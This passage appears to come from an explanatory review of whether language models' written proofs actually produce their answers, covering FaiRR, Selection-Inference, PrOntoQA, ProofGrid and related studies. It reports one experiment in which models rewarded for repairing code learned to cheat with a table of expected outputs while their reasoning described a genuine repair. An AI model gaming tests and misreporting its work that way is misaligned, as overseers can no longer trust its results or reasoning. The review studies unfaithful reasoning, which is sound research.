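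RP and LP puzzles use the same vocabulary and sentence templates, so the usual explanations for errors, such as an unfamiliar format, don't apply. A better explanation is that BERT learned part of the procedure. The RP model got 99.3% of two-step LP puzzles and 96.0% of three-step ones right without having trained on any LP puzzles, which would be unlikely if it had learned only crude counts. It may have followed short chains properly and relied on statistics for longer ones. This explanation fits the LP model less well, since that model got only 66.9% of one-step RP puzzles right.

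*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Chomsky's distinction to set a stricter standard. It tests models on families of problems that grow in size while requiring the same knowledge, and treats failure as evidence against competence. By that standard, a model that gets three steps right and then fails wouldn't count as competent.

Later training experiments show that the collapse is avoidable. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers only on RP puzzles up to depth six and tested them on LP puzzles of the same depths. An eight-layer network that answered directly got 87.9% right on RP and 56.8% on LP. They then made three changes:

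- They gave many training puzzles a near-copy with the opposite answer.
- They let every part of the puzzle attend to every other part, as BERT already does.
- They trained the network to write derivations as well as to answer directly.

LP accuracy rose to 85.7%, and a 128-layer version that still answered directly reached 100%. The derivation training helped most; without it, the near-copies lowered RP accuracy by an average of 27.5 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network that depends on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once those shortcuts are gone.

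They also built a network that applies a single layer eight times. On six-step RP puzzles, its internal state tended to settle on an answer before the sixth pass. On LP puzzles it took at least six passes, as forward chaining would. They interpret the early settling as a shortcut, but it could be sound reasoning. A network can merge "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C", which shortens a chain faster than going one step at a time, and they found signs of this in another network when rules had only one condition. Either way, the same weights seem to have handled the two kinds of puzzle differently, so whether a network reasons may depend on the input.

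### Shortcuts in newer models

Recent language models usually write out their reasoning before answering, which greatly improves their accuracy on these puzzles. Vompa and Tammet gave RP and LP puzzles to open models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to chance on LP from depth two onward, and below 70% on RP beyond depth two. With a chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both. The All-At-Once ProofWriter, by contrast, gave its verdicts first, and they were nearly always right.

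Harder problems, such as 3-SAT, can also allow shortcuts. In 3-SAT, a solver receives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them, or report that none exist. Random formulas with few clauses per variable nearly always have a solution and those with many nearly always have none, so the ratio of clauses to variables often predicts whether a solution exists. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, found that most models' accuracy at finding solutions dropped to about 10% between these extremes, where the ratio is a poor predictor. These formulas are also the hardest to solve by any method, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the models had relied on the ratio. DeepSeek's R1 did much better on these formulas and was almost perfect on Horn-SAT, which uses the same kind of rules as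 SimpleLogic.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) controls for length by pairing each unsolvable 3-SAT formula with a copy that one small edit made solvable. A model scored a point only if it judged both versions correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" would give 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero. With 25 or more variables, nearly all of the 12 models had an accuracy of about 50%, and their pair scores often fell below 20%. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5, with a pair score of 79% at 25 variables. At 50 variables it scored 35%, although only about a fifth of its runs finished. On formulas with two-part clauses, which are much easier to solve, GPT-5 remained strong up to 50 variables. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably no longer show what the best models can do.

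A second safeguard is to ask for the solution itself, which a program can check like a proof. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does this with seven open models, because a model that tends to answer "satisfiable" can look more accurate than it is.

A model can write out its steps and still take a shortcut. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to solve arithmetic problems by writing an intermediate result and then the answer. Some problems allowed a shortcut, such as multiplication by zero, which makes the answer zero whatever the intermediate result is. The transformers more often skipped the intermediate step in reaching their answer on these problems.

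## FaiRR: making the answer depend on the proof

A model can't bypass its written reasoning if the component that produces the verdict has only that reasoning to work from. Sanyal and colleagues built FaiRR ("Faithful and Robust Reasoner") on this principle. It solves the same puzzles as ProofWriter, but divides each deduction among three separately trained networks and limits what each can read.

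### One cycle

Suppose FaiRR has to judge "Charlie is quiet" in the puzzle about Charlie, Erin and Dave.

1. The rule selector reads the statement, all the facts and all the rules, and picks one rule. It might pick rule 11 (anyone blue is kind).
2. The fact selector reads the statement, rule 11 and all the facts, but no other rules. It picks fact 16 (Charlie is blue).
3. The knowledge composer reads only rule 11 and fact 16, and writes "Charlie is kind".

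FaiRR adds this conclusion to the facts and starts again. The second cycle uses rule 12 to get "Charlie is young", and the third uses rule 18 to get "Charlie is quiet". The rule selector then outputs a stop signal, and a simple program looks up the verdict among the facts and conclusions, as in the Iterative version of ProofWriter. The proof is the record of which rules and facts the selectors picked.

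At each step, ProofWriter reads the whole theory, writes a conclusion, and only then identifies the rule and facts behind it. FaiRR selects the rule and facts first, and its composer writes the conclusion from those alone.

### From depth four to depth five

The table shows answer / proof percentages on open-world puzzles after training on depths up to three. Both ProofWriter columns are for T5-large, which FaiRR uses as its composer.

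| Depth | FaiRR | Iterative ProofWriter | All-At-Once ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.5 / 96.1 | 98.9 / 96.4 | 99.7 / 97.6 |
| 3 | 93.4 / 85.5 | 98.4 / 95.5 | 99.7 / 91.2 |
| 4 | 88.8 / 77.4 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 99.5 / 46.9 |
| 5 | 79.2 / 68.1 | 96.5 / 82.3 | 98.9 / 24.4 |

From depth four to depth five, FaiRR's answer accuracy falls by 9.6 points and its proof accuracy by 9.3. All-At-Once ProofWriter loses 0.6 points of answer accuracy and 22.5 of proof accuracy, and the Iterative version loses 1.0 and 11.1. Sanyal and colleagues argue that if answers and proofs came from the same reasoning, both accuracies should fall together, as they do in FaiRR.

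FaiRR's design reduces its accuracy, which is 17 points lower than the Iterative version's at depth five. Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 of FaiRR's errors by hand, on puzzles of depth three or less, and found that in 80% of them the rule selector gave the stop signal before FaiRR had derived everything it needed. FaiRR's selectors use the statement to pick relevant rules, which makes FaiRR about 3.5 times faster than the exhaustive Iterative version, but on deep problems it misses about 5% of the conclusions it needs.

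### Does an unequal drop show unfaithful reasoning?

Let g again be the share of failed proofs that still come with the right verdict. If g stays constant while proof accuracy falls by d points, answer accuracy falls by (1 − g)d points. A system that guessed among three verdicts whenever its proof failed would have a g of 1/3, so a 22.5-point fall in proof accuracy would lower its answer accuracy by 15 points. All-At-Once, which writes its answer before its proof, lost only 0.6 points.

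By the same calculation, the Iterative version should have lost 7.4 points, and it actually lost 1.0. Sanyal and colleagues count this gap against it too, but its answers come from the statements it derives, so an unequal drop doesn't show that a system's answers are independent of its derivations.

FaiRR's equal drop in proof and answer accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears only between depths four and five. Proof accuracy fell by 10.6 points and answer accuracy by 5.1 from depth two to three, then by 8.1 and 4.6 from depth three to four. The gap between the two scores was wider for FaiRR than for Iterative ProofWriter at depths three and four. At depth five, FaiRR's gap was narrower than Iterative ProofWriter's 14.2 points, but it was still 11.1 points.

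The drops depend on the kind of mistakes a system makes. Between depths four and five, FaiRR's share of wrong verdicts rose from 11.2% to 20.8%, while the share of questions with a right verdict and a failed proof barely changed (11.4% and 11.1%). Stopping early would produce this pattern, because if FaiRR stops before deriving a provable statement, it answers "unknown" and gets both the verdict and the proof wrong. Iterative ProofWriter rarely misses a statement it needs, and its failed proofs probably come mostly from citation errors.

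### How the answer can survive a failed proof

In a system that takes its verdict from its derivation, several kinds of mistake can spoil the proof and leave the verdict intact. In Charlie's puzzle they might look like this:

- A wrong citation: Iterative ProofWriter correctly adds "Charlie is young" but cites rule 10 for it instead of rule 12.
- A missing premise: FaiRR's fact selector picks "Charlie is big" for rule 18 and leaves out "Charlie is young". The composer writes "Charlie is quiet" anyway.
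- A surplus premise: the fact selector also picks "Dave is white", and the composer ignores it, but exact matching rejects the proof.
- An invalid step to a true conclusion: FaiRR picks rule 10 and "Charlie is big", and the composer runs the rule backwards to get "Charlie is young".

FaiRR gets a provable statement right only if it derives the statement or its negation, so stopping early can't explain its 11-point gap at depth five. In every case that makes up the gap, FaiRR must have written the right sentence but recorded a proof that didn't match. Sanyal and colleagues don't report which mistakes were most common in these cases.

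### Unfamiliar names, and "Dave is quiet"

Sanyal and colleagues ran two further tests of the steps themselves. In the first, they took puzzles of depth three or less and replaced every name with one that wasn't in the training data, such as Paul, Molly or "the janitor", while keeping the logic the same. Iterative ProofWriter's answer accuracy fell from 99.8% on ordinary puzzles to 89.6%, and FaiRR's fell from 99.2% to 96.8%. At depth three, ProofWriter got 72.7% of answers right and FaiRR got 89.8%.

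They conclude that ProofWriter relies more than FaiRR on accidental patterns involving names. This seems plausible, but the results of the other substitutions fit it less well. With unfamiliar adjectives instead of names, ProofWriter did slightly better than FaiRR (97.8% against 96.7%). With both changed, it scored 94.8%, higher than with new names alone, although the combined change should be at least as hard. These tests measure robustness, and a system could follow its own derivation faithfully and still handle new names badly.

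The second test is more directly about faithfulness. Sanyal and colleagues took puzzles with new names where Iterative ProofWriter had made mistakes, deleted every sentence the step didn't need, and then put sentences back.

Given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", ProofWriter correctly concluded "Chris is quiet" and cited both sentences. Given "Steve is blue" as well, it concluded "Dave is quiet" and cited the same two sentences. The puzzle doesn't mention anyone called Dave, though the original puzzles do. With two more sentences added, it again concluded "Dave is quiet", this time citing "Steve is blue". On the full puzzle, it added "Dave is quiet" to the theory, then concluded "Dave is not a cat", citing a rule that quiet people are cold.

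The first two results are the most informative because the conclusion changed even though the cited sentences were identical and only an uncited sentence differed. ProofWriter must therefore have used something besides the sentences it cited. This is much better evidence than the unequal drops, but it covers only a few examples, which Sanyal and colleagues chose because ProofWriter had failed on them. It also concerns only the citations, and the final answer still depends on the derived statements, including any false ones about Dave.

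FaiRR's composer receives only the cited sentences, so uncited ones can't influence it, but it still makes other mistakes. For example, from "the racer needs the janitor" and the rule "if someone needs the janitor then the janitor likes the racer", it concluded "the janitor likes the race". Because the modules are separate, Sanyal and colleagues could trace such errors to the composer. Retraining only the composer on the new names raised answer accuracy from 96.8% to 98.5%, while retraining only the fact selector made almost no difference.

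### Entailer: choosing the answer with the best proof

*Entailer* describes a system that works in the opposite direction, from candidate answers back to reasons. It answers multiple-choice science questions without a supplied theory, so it must generate its own premises. For "a paperclip is made of metal", it might generate the premises that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. The same model then scores how likely each premise is to be true and whether the premises support the conclusion. The proof's score is the product of these scores. Entailer can break a premise down further if that raises the score, and it picks the answer whose proof scores highest.

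This did not reduce accuracy. On two sets of questions, Entailer got 75.2% and 75.4% right, while the same model judging the candidate answers directly got 75.2% and 74.1%. When the researchers combined the two methods by taking whichever answer had the higher confidence score, the chosen answer differed from the one with the best proof on 16.8% and 14.2% of the questions.

The proofs were less reliable than the guarantee might suggest. Human judges looked at proofs of 100 correct answers and found that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70%. For 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right, the researchers attributed 47% of the errors to faulty reasoning, 33% to a false premise, and the rest to the question itself.

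In 20% of the 51 failures, the fault was a premise that nearly repeated the conclusion. The score of such a proof depends heavily on the probability the model initially assigns to the answer. The proof scores still determine the answer, as the design requires, but the proof adds almost no information beyond that initial probability.

### Selection-Inference: hiding the question

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) used a general-purpose language model for both parts of each step, with a few worked examples in its instructions. The selection part reads the question and chooses facts only from the supplied sentences and earlier conclusions, so it can't invent a premise. The inference part reads the chosen facts, without the question, and writes a conclusion. This first version ran for a fixed number of steps and took the last conclusion as its answer.

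Here the restriction improved accuracy. Across ten reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75% right with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with an ordinary chain of thought, and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger got 44.03% with a chain of thought. Breaking the problem into small steps probably helped these weak models more than losing access to the question hurt them.

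A follow-up paper, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), added a module that decides when to stop and a search for better derivations. It defines a derivation as connected if every premise comes from the supplied sentences or an earlier conclusion, and as valid if each step is also logically correct. The design guarantees that derivations are connected but can't guarantee that each step is correct, because a language model still writes each conclusion.

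They also tested directly whether answers depended on derivations by removing all the facts from ProofWriter puzzles and leaving only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. A baseline model that wrote a whole proof and then an answer lost only 4.3 points of accuracy, falling to 61.2%. Selection-Inference lost 48.8 points, falling to 29.5%, and answered "unknown" in 69.7% of cases. Writing the proof first was evidently not enough to make the baseline use it.

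The same figures also show a weakness in Selection-Inference. If it answered "unknown" on 69.7% of the questions and was right on 29.5%, then nearly all of its true-or-false answers were right, even though it had no facts to reason from. It may have got the answers from the rules alone. For example, a selector that reads the question "Is Charlie quiet?" can pick the rule that ends in "quiet", and the inference part can then write "Charlie is quiet" without checking the rule's conditions. Nothing in the design prevents this invalid step, even when it produces the right answer.

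### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

These designs guarantee which inputs each step receives. FaiRR's composer receives one rule and some facts. A "true" or "false" verdict requires a matching sentence among the facts and derived statements. Anyone can check this from the design without testing the model.

The guarantee doesn't cover how each module decides. FaiRR's rule selector reads the statement and the whole theory, so it could use a shortcut, such as the rule counts in SimpleLogic, to guess that the statement is provable and then look for rules that lead to it. The proof might be valid, but it wouldn't show why the selector chose those rules.

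"Unknown" verdicts are the most vulnerable to this because they have no derivation behind them. FaiRR gives one whenever the rule selector stops before reaching the statement or its negation, and the output would not show whether a shortcut made it stop. FaiRR got 99.4% of the unprovable statements right, but on those, stopping early still gives the correct answer.

A stricter test is to change a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* defines a model as reasoning step by step only if its answer follows the written intermediate result, even when someone has replaced that result with one that doesn't fit the problem. FaiRR's composer should largely pass this test because it has no access to the original problem. Its selectors might not, since they still receive the statement and all the original facts.

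### The same idea in 2026

Researchers still use this approach, but recent versions apply the restriction inside a single language model. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) let a model read the question while it writes its chain of thought, then block its attention to the question when it starts writing the answer, so the answer has to draw on the reasoning. They also train the model on examples that make the answer follow the reasoning, including some where the question contains a misleading hint.

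One of their tests keeps the reasoning fixed and replaces the question. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, this changed the answer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 32.4% of the time before they applied their method and 0.8% afterwards. Accuracy stayed about the same (86.2% and 86.8%). The method worked less well on yes-or-no questions, where the model still needs access to the proposition it is judging. On one such dataset, the share of answers that changed rose from 38.2% to 48.0%.

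The guarantee is weaker than FaiRR's, whose composer receives only text. Here the model computes its internal states for the reasoning with the question still in its input, and the answer draws on those states as well as the words, so information about the question can reach the answer without appearing in the text. Wang and colleagues tried deleting the question and letting the model answer from the written reasoning alone, but this lowered both accuracy and faithfulness scores. They also warn that training a model to make the text alone determine the answer could produce reasoning that simply states the answer, much like Entailer's near-repetitions.

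In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) changed how the model is trained instead of restricting it when it answers. They require faithful reasoning to contain enough to determine the answer, include everything in the question that affected the answer, and cause the answer. The baseline that kept answering after Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts would fail the last requirement.

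In one experiment, models received rewards for repairing faulty code so that it passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never mentioned the table and described a genuine repair instead. One of the new methods lets only the reasoning part of the text directly shape the training updates. With this method, the reasoning mentioned the table much more often, but the models kept cheating, and their code passed only about 32% of the hidden tests.

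## PrOntoQA and ProofGrid: language models' written proofs checked by program

The systems described so far wrote their proofs in a fixed format, which made the proofs easy to compare with an answer key. A general language model writes its chain of thought in ordinary sentences, so a program has to work out what each sentence claims before it can check the chain.

### Turning sentences back into logic

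In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) controlled the language of the puzzles so that a program could check the models' written proofs. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, contains puzzles about chains of categories, such as "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals". A program generates each puzzle by using a simple grammar to turn logical formulas into sentences. Saparov and He gave eight solved puzzles and then a new one to OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The models mostly copied the style of the examples, so a program could use the same grammar to turn their sentences back into formulas.

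Suppose that Fae is a cat and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The reference proof says that Fae is a cat and therefore a carnivore, and that no carnivore is herbivorous. The program classifies each step of the model's version in three ways:

- It checks whether the step follows from the puzzle and the earlier steps. A step is strictly valid if it needs only the kind of inference used in the reference proofs, as in "Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore". It is broadly valid if it needs another rule, such as the one that merges "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals".
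- It checks whether the step makes one inference or several. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
- It checks whether the step stays on the route to the conclusion. "Fae is a carnivore, so Fae is a mammal" is valid but doesn't help to prove anything about herbivores. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

A proof counts as correct if a path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if there are bad steps outside that path. Strict proof accuracy accepts only steps that make a single, strictly valid inference and follow the correct path to the conclusion. "Skip" accuracy also allows skipped steps, "broad" accuracy allows broadly valid ones, and "valid" accuracy allows any valid step. Every puzzle has exactly one proof, so a model can't lose points for finding a different one, as it can under exact matching against a reference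 proof.

### When answers track proofs

Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 puzzles each and compared answer accuracy with four proof scores. Answer accuracy followed the skip and valid scores fairly closely but not the strict and broad ones. They concluded that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning on these puzzles, and that the loosest proof score is the best of the four.

This argument is partly circular, because the proof score was chosen for its agreement with the answers and then used as evidence for trusting them. It also compares averages for whole experiments, which can rise and fall together even if some right answers come with bad proofs. Still, the result is very different from the one for All-At-Once ProofWriter, whose proof accuracy fell sharply while its answers stayed right. One likely reason is that InstructGPT wrote its chain of thought before its answer, so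 it could use the chain to reach the answer.

The agreement also depends on careful puzzle design. In puzzles without distracting sentences, InstructGPT got almost every answer right, and it could have done so without reasoning. If the question is whether Sally is a vertebrate, and only one sentence in the puzzle mentions vertebrates, a model can answer by checking whether that sentence contains "not". Saparov and He removed this shortcut by adding a sentence about an unrelated category, such as "every insect is not a vertebrate".

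### Valid steps in the wrong direction

On five-step puzzles about invented categories, 93.2% of the proof steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. But when the puzzle listed its rules in the opposite order from the proof, InstructGPT got only 54.5% of the proofs right, even on the loosest score. Saparov and He describe this as chance level, which is accurate for true-or-false answers, but random guessing would almost never produce a correct proof.

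The first mistake in a failed proof was usually a valid but misleading step. In one puzzle, Alex is a "zumpus" and the question is whether Alex is hot. InstructGPT correctly derived "Alex is a dumpus". It could then have settled the question with the rule "every dumpus is not hot", but it used "dumpuses are vumpuses" instead and continued up the chain until no rules were left. It then invented a rule, reasoned in a circle, and finished with "Alex is feisty. True", when the correct answer was "false".

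A proof that goes wrong like this can still end in the right answer. In another puzzle, about whether Polly is angry, InstructGPT missed the rule it needed and later made up the rule "Wumpuses are not angry", ending with the wrong answer, "false". If it had made up the opposite rule, its answer would have been right, but the proof would have been just as bad.

Two attempts to improve the search barely changed proof accuracy. Sampling 40 chains of thought and choosing the one with the most support raised it from 54.5% to 56%, and showing the model examples that backtrack from dead ends raised it to 55%. Each test used only 100 puzzles, so neither gain is strong evidence of improvement. Larger models made fewer invalid steps than smaller ones, but misleading steps became their most common first mistake.

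### True, false and invented worlds

PrOntoQA puzzles come in three kinds. Some use true statements about real categories, some use real words in false statements such as "all mammals are cats", and some use invented words. InstructGPT scored only slightly lower on the false puzzles than on those with invented words. It did much better on the true puzzles, where its proof accuracy didn't drop when proofs went from three steps to five.

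Saparov and He explain that the model could use what it already knew to skip steps. Someone who knows that cats are vertebrates can say so without first reasoning that cats are carnivores and carnivores are mammals. The shorter proof may be valid, but a good score on true worlds then partly measures prior knowledge, and the written steps may have contributed little to the answer.

### A proof language that fits in a prompt

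*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, by Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou, uses ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, or restore missing parts. Most of the tasks use formulas built from letters with no real-world meaning, so models can't rely on what they know about the world. The main paper covers 24 models released between late 2024 and early 2026.

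The models write in NDL, a small proof language that the prompt describes in full. Here is a short proof in it, where "==>" means "if … then" and "&" means "and":

```
assert premise-1 := (A ==> (B & D))
assert premise-2 := (B ==> C)
# Goal: (A ==> C)

assume A {
  (B & D) BY mp on premise-1, A;
  B BY left-and on (B & D);
  C BY mp on premise-2, B
}
```

The proof temporarily assumes A. The rule "mp" (modus ponens) takes "if A then B and D" together with A and gives "B and D". The rule "left-and" extracts B, and a second use of "mp" gives C. The closing brace ends the assumption and leaves the goal, "if A then C". Each rule may use only premises, assumptions still in force, and formulas already derived.

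This makes checking mechanical. If the model wrote "right-and" instead of "left-and", the rule would give D, and the line claiming B would be wrong. Using C after the closing brace would also be wrong, because C holds only under the assumption A.

### Strict and tolerant checking

The second mistake is more serious, because C doesn't follow from the premises. In the first, B does follow from "B and D", and the model has only named the wrong rule. A strict checker rejects both proofs, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a second, "instrumented" checker that allows the first kind of mistake.

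The tolerant checker first repairs the notation, for example by adding missing braces or replacing square brackets. It then checks the proof line by line, allowing small errors in using the rules, such as confusing left with right, swapping "A and B" for "B and A", or dropping a double negation. It stops at the first error it does not allow, typically a step that uses a formula the model hasn't derived or a rule applied to formulas of the wrong form. This checker accepted GPT-5.2's mistake with "if and only if".

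The strict checker rejected a proof by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a step near the top of the proof, although the model's explanation in English was correct. NDL reads "p & q & r" as "p & (q & r)", so "left-and" gives p, but the proof was written as if it gave "p & q".

The next table gives results, in per cent, for 11 of the models on PL1-PW, a set of 400 fairly easy proof-writing problems. Three quarters of the problems use at most three different letters.

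| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 92 |
| o3 | 53 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 21 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 |

Across all 24 models, the tolerant checker raised scores by an average of 19 points. DeepSeek R1 gained the most, 39 points. The weakest models gained little because their proofs had more serious errors, and the strongest gained little because their proofs had few minor errors to overlook.

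The difference between the two columns shows that proof accuracy depends heavily on how strict the checker is. It does not measure the gap between answers and proofs. Every conclusion in PL1-PW follows from its premises, so a model could get 100% of the verdicts right by always answering "yes". Compared with that perfect verdict score, the same 400 GPT-5.1 proofs would leave a gap of 22 points under the stricter check and 3 points under the more lenient one.

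Arkoudas and Batzoglou are unsure how to judge the forgiven errors. A skilled logician would probably also make mistakes when first using a new notation. On the other hand, NDL has few rules, the prompt explains them with examples, and following stated rules is part of reasoning. The tolerant score seems the better guide to whether a model found a sound argument, since the checker still rejects conclusions that don't follow.

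Some failures are clearly more than slips. In one problem, GPT-5 had to prove "A and C". It split the argument into two cases, and in one of them it asserted A, which it still had to prove. The conclusion follows from the premises, but by a different argument.

The gap between the two scores is less predictable on harder tasks. In PL2-PW, a model reads a description of a logic circuit with a wrong output and must prove that at least one gate is faulty. The problems have a median of 18 letters instead of three. They all follow one template, so a model could in principle work out the method once and reuse it, but most models failed to do so reliably.

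In another task, the model has to fill in missing parts of a proof hundreds of lines long. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 38% of these problems right under the tolerant checker, and GPT-5.2 got 32%. Under the strict checker, GPT-5.2 did better, with 28% to GPT-5.4's 14%. There were only 50 problems, so the ranking is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored highest on PL1-PW, got 6% under both checkers.

### Finding the error as well as the verdict

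In another ProofGrid task, models read 300 proofs, half of them faulty, and decide whether each is correct. If they reject a proof, they must also identify its first error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report one score for the yes-or-no verdict and another for the full task.

GPT-4o got 51% of the verdicts right, about what guessing would give, and 23% on the full task. OpenAI's o3 got 92% and 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% and 94%. So a right verdict from a weak model often came without the right reason, and this was much rarer for the strongest models. (A later case, VAIR, looks at models as graders of ordinary mathematical solutions.)

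The opposite mismatch also occurred, with a wrong verdict followed by correct reasoning. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, then went through it in the space for describing the error and concluded that it had no errors.

### Rejecting one's own inferences

A model's judgments can also be inconsistent across tasks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found models that wrote a correct proof and later rejected that proof when asked to check it. They also found models that wrote faulty steps but recognised those steps as faulty when shown them alone.

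Sometimes the inconsistency appears within a single task. Strictly applied, De Morgan's law turns "not both not-A and C" into "not-not-A or not-C", and reaching "A or not-C" takes another step. GPT-5 rejected one proof for omitting that step but accepted the same omission elsewhere without comment.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and devised an Epistemic Stability Index to measure it. The index compares a model's outputs on related tasks, such as the inferences in its own proofs and its judgments of whether those inferences hold when it sees them separately. They report high instability even among the best models, including models that do well on each task alone.

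Tafjord and colleagues' step test for ProofWriter was similar, but they used a model's agreement with its own steps as a reason to trust a proof. The index instead counts disagreement as a defect in the model.

Such disagreement is indirect evidence about faithfulness. If a model writes a step that it would reject when checking it in isolation, it may have written the step only to reach the conclusion, which would make the proof a post hoc rationalization. But models can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some disagreement would appear even if writing and checking relied on the same judgment. High stability doesn't prove that the reasoning is good, because a model can make the same mistake in both settings.

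### Does the gap grow with scale?

If larger models reason better, their proof accuracy should catch up with their answer accuracy, but they also know more and may need the proof less to reach the right answer. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) reported that the gap between the two widens as models grow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou dispute this and say the gap shrinks for the best and largest models.

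Nguyen and colleagues used factual questions that take several steps to answer. For example, to name a brother of Justin Bieber, a model can say that Justin is the child of Jeremy Bieber and that Jeremy is the father of Jaxon Bieber. To check such a chain, a program matches each sentence with the most similar fact in Freebase, a database of about 126 million facts. The reasoning passes if every match is close enough, each step starts where the previous one ended, and the chain leads from the question to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning that passes "faithful", but their test checks whether the stated reasoning is correct and doesn't show how the model reached its answer, so it corresponds to proof accuracy.

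The table shows their scores for answers and reasoning on two question sets, CWQ and GrailQA. ChatGPT's size is an estimate that OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

| Model | Parameters | CWQ answer / reasoning | CWQ gap | GrailQA answer / reasoning | GrailQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 36.5 / 25.2 | 11.3 | 16.4 / 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen | 7B | 32.5 / 19.4 | 13.1 | 13.4 / 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen | 14B | 40.4 / 27.4 | 13.0 | 18.8 / 2.1 | 16.7 |
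| Vicuna | 33B | 44.5 / 15.9 | 28.6 | 18.3 / 1.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 49.8 / 34.0 | 15.8 | 22.1 / 2.9 | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT | 175B | 49.9 / 37.1 | 12.7 | 23.7 / 4.2 | 19.5 |

The average gap is 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA. It grows fairly steadily with model size on GrailQA but not on CWQ, where ChatGPT has a smaller gap than the smallest Qwen model and the mid-sized Vicuna has the widest.

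Even the GrailQA trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Every model's reasoning score there is below 5%, so the gap nearly equals the answer score, and it grows because larger models answer more questions correctly. Dividing the reasoning score by the answer score roughly estimates the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. For ChatGPT, the largest of the six models, this share is about 74% on CWQ and 18% on GrailQA, the highest on both.

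The checking method probably also exaggerates the gap somewhat. Two people reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses, and the program had rejected about 16% of the chains they judged correct and accepted a few they judged incorrect. If those error rates hold for the whole set, ChatGPT's reasoning score should be about five points higher, which would remove about two fifths of its gap on CWQ.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models may know the answer without having to reason their way to it. This fits the PrOntoQA results on true worlds and another of their own tests, in which models had to tell valid chains from corrupted ones. ChatGPT did this correctly about 90% of the time, much more often than it wrote a valid chain itself.

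The evidence for a shrinking gap comes from the proof-checking task. The gap between the verdict score and the full score is 28 points for GPT-4o, 10 for o3, and 2 or 3 for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But this compares models by ability more than by size, since developers haven't published the sizes of most of them. Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, ranks in the lower half with a gap of 9 points.

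The gap shrinks partly because a model that scores 94% on the full task can't have a gap of more than 6 points. The gap can also be small when a model does badly on both measures. On a harder set of 50 proofs, each more than 700 lines long, four leading models had gaps of 2 to 4 points. None of them got more than 69% of the verdicts right, although always answering "correct" would have scored 82%.

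The two findings can therefore both be true. As models improve, answer accuracy may at first rise faster than reasoning accuracy, but the gap must then close as both approach 100%. PRover's gap narrowed in this way when it had more training questions. Nguyen and colleagues' models had reasoning scores between 1% and 37%, far below the level at which the gap has to close.

The studies also measure different abilities. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model's answer with its own reasoning, on questions whose answers it might have memorized. In the checking task, the model judges a proof about meaningless letters that it usually didn't write. The gap in that task comes only from faulty proofs, because a correct proof needs no explanation. A model could become very good at locating errors and still write poor reasons for facts it has memorized.

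A fairer test of scale would use the same problems and models that differ in little except size. The closest case in either study is Qwen, where doubling the number of parameters from 7 to 14 billion left the gap unchanged on CWQ and widened it by 5 points on GrailQA.

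## Word problems: training on final answers and what it does to the steps

Model size is one possible cause of the gap between answers and reasoning, and training is another. Developers train language models on mathematics partly through rewards, and the easiest reward to compute depends only on the final answer. Consider this problem:

Nora buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils. She keeps 6 pencils and shares the rest equally among 5 friends. How many does each friend get?

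A sound solution takes three steps:

1. 3 × 12 = 36 pencils.
2. 36 − 6 = 30 pencils to share.
3. 30 ÷ 5 = 6 each.

Here is a solution with two mistakes:

1. 3 × 12 = 30 pencils.
2. 30 ÷ 5 = 6 each.

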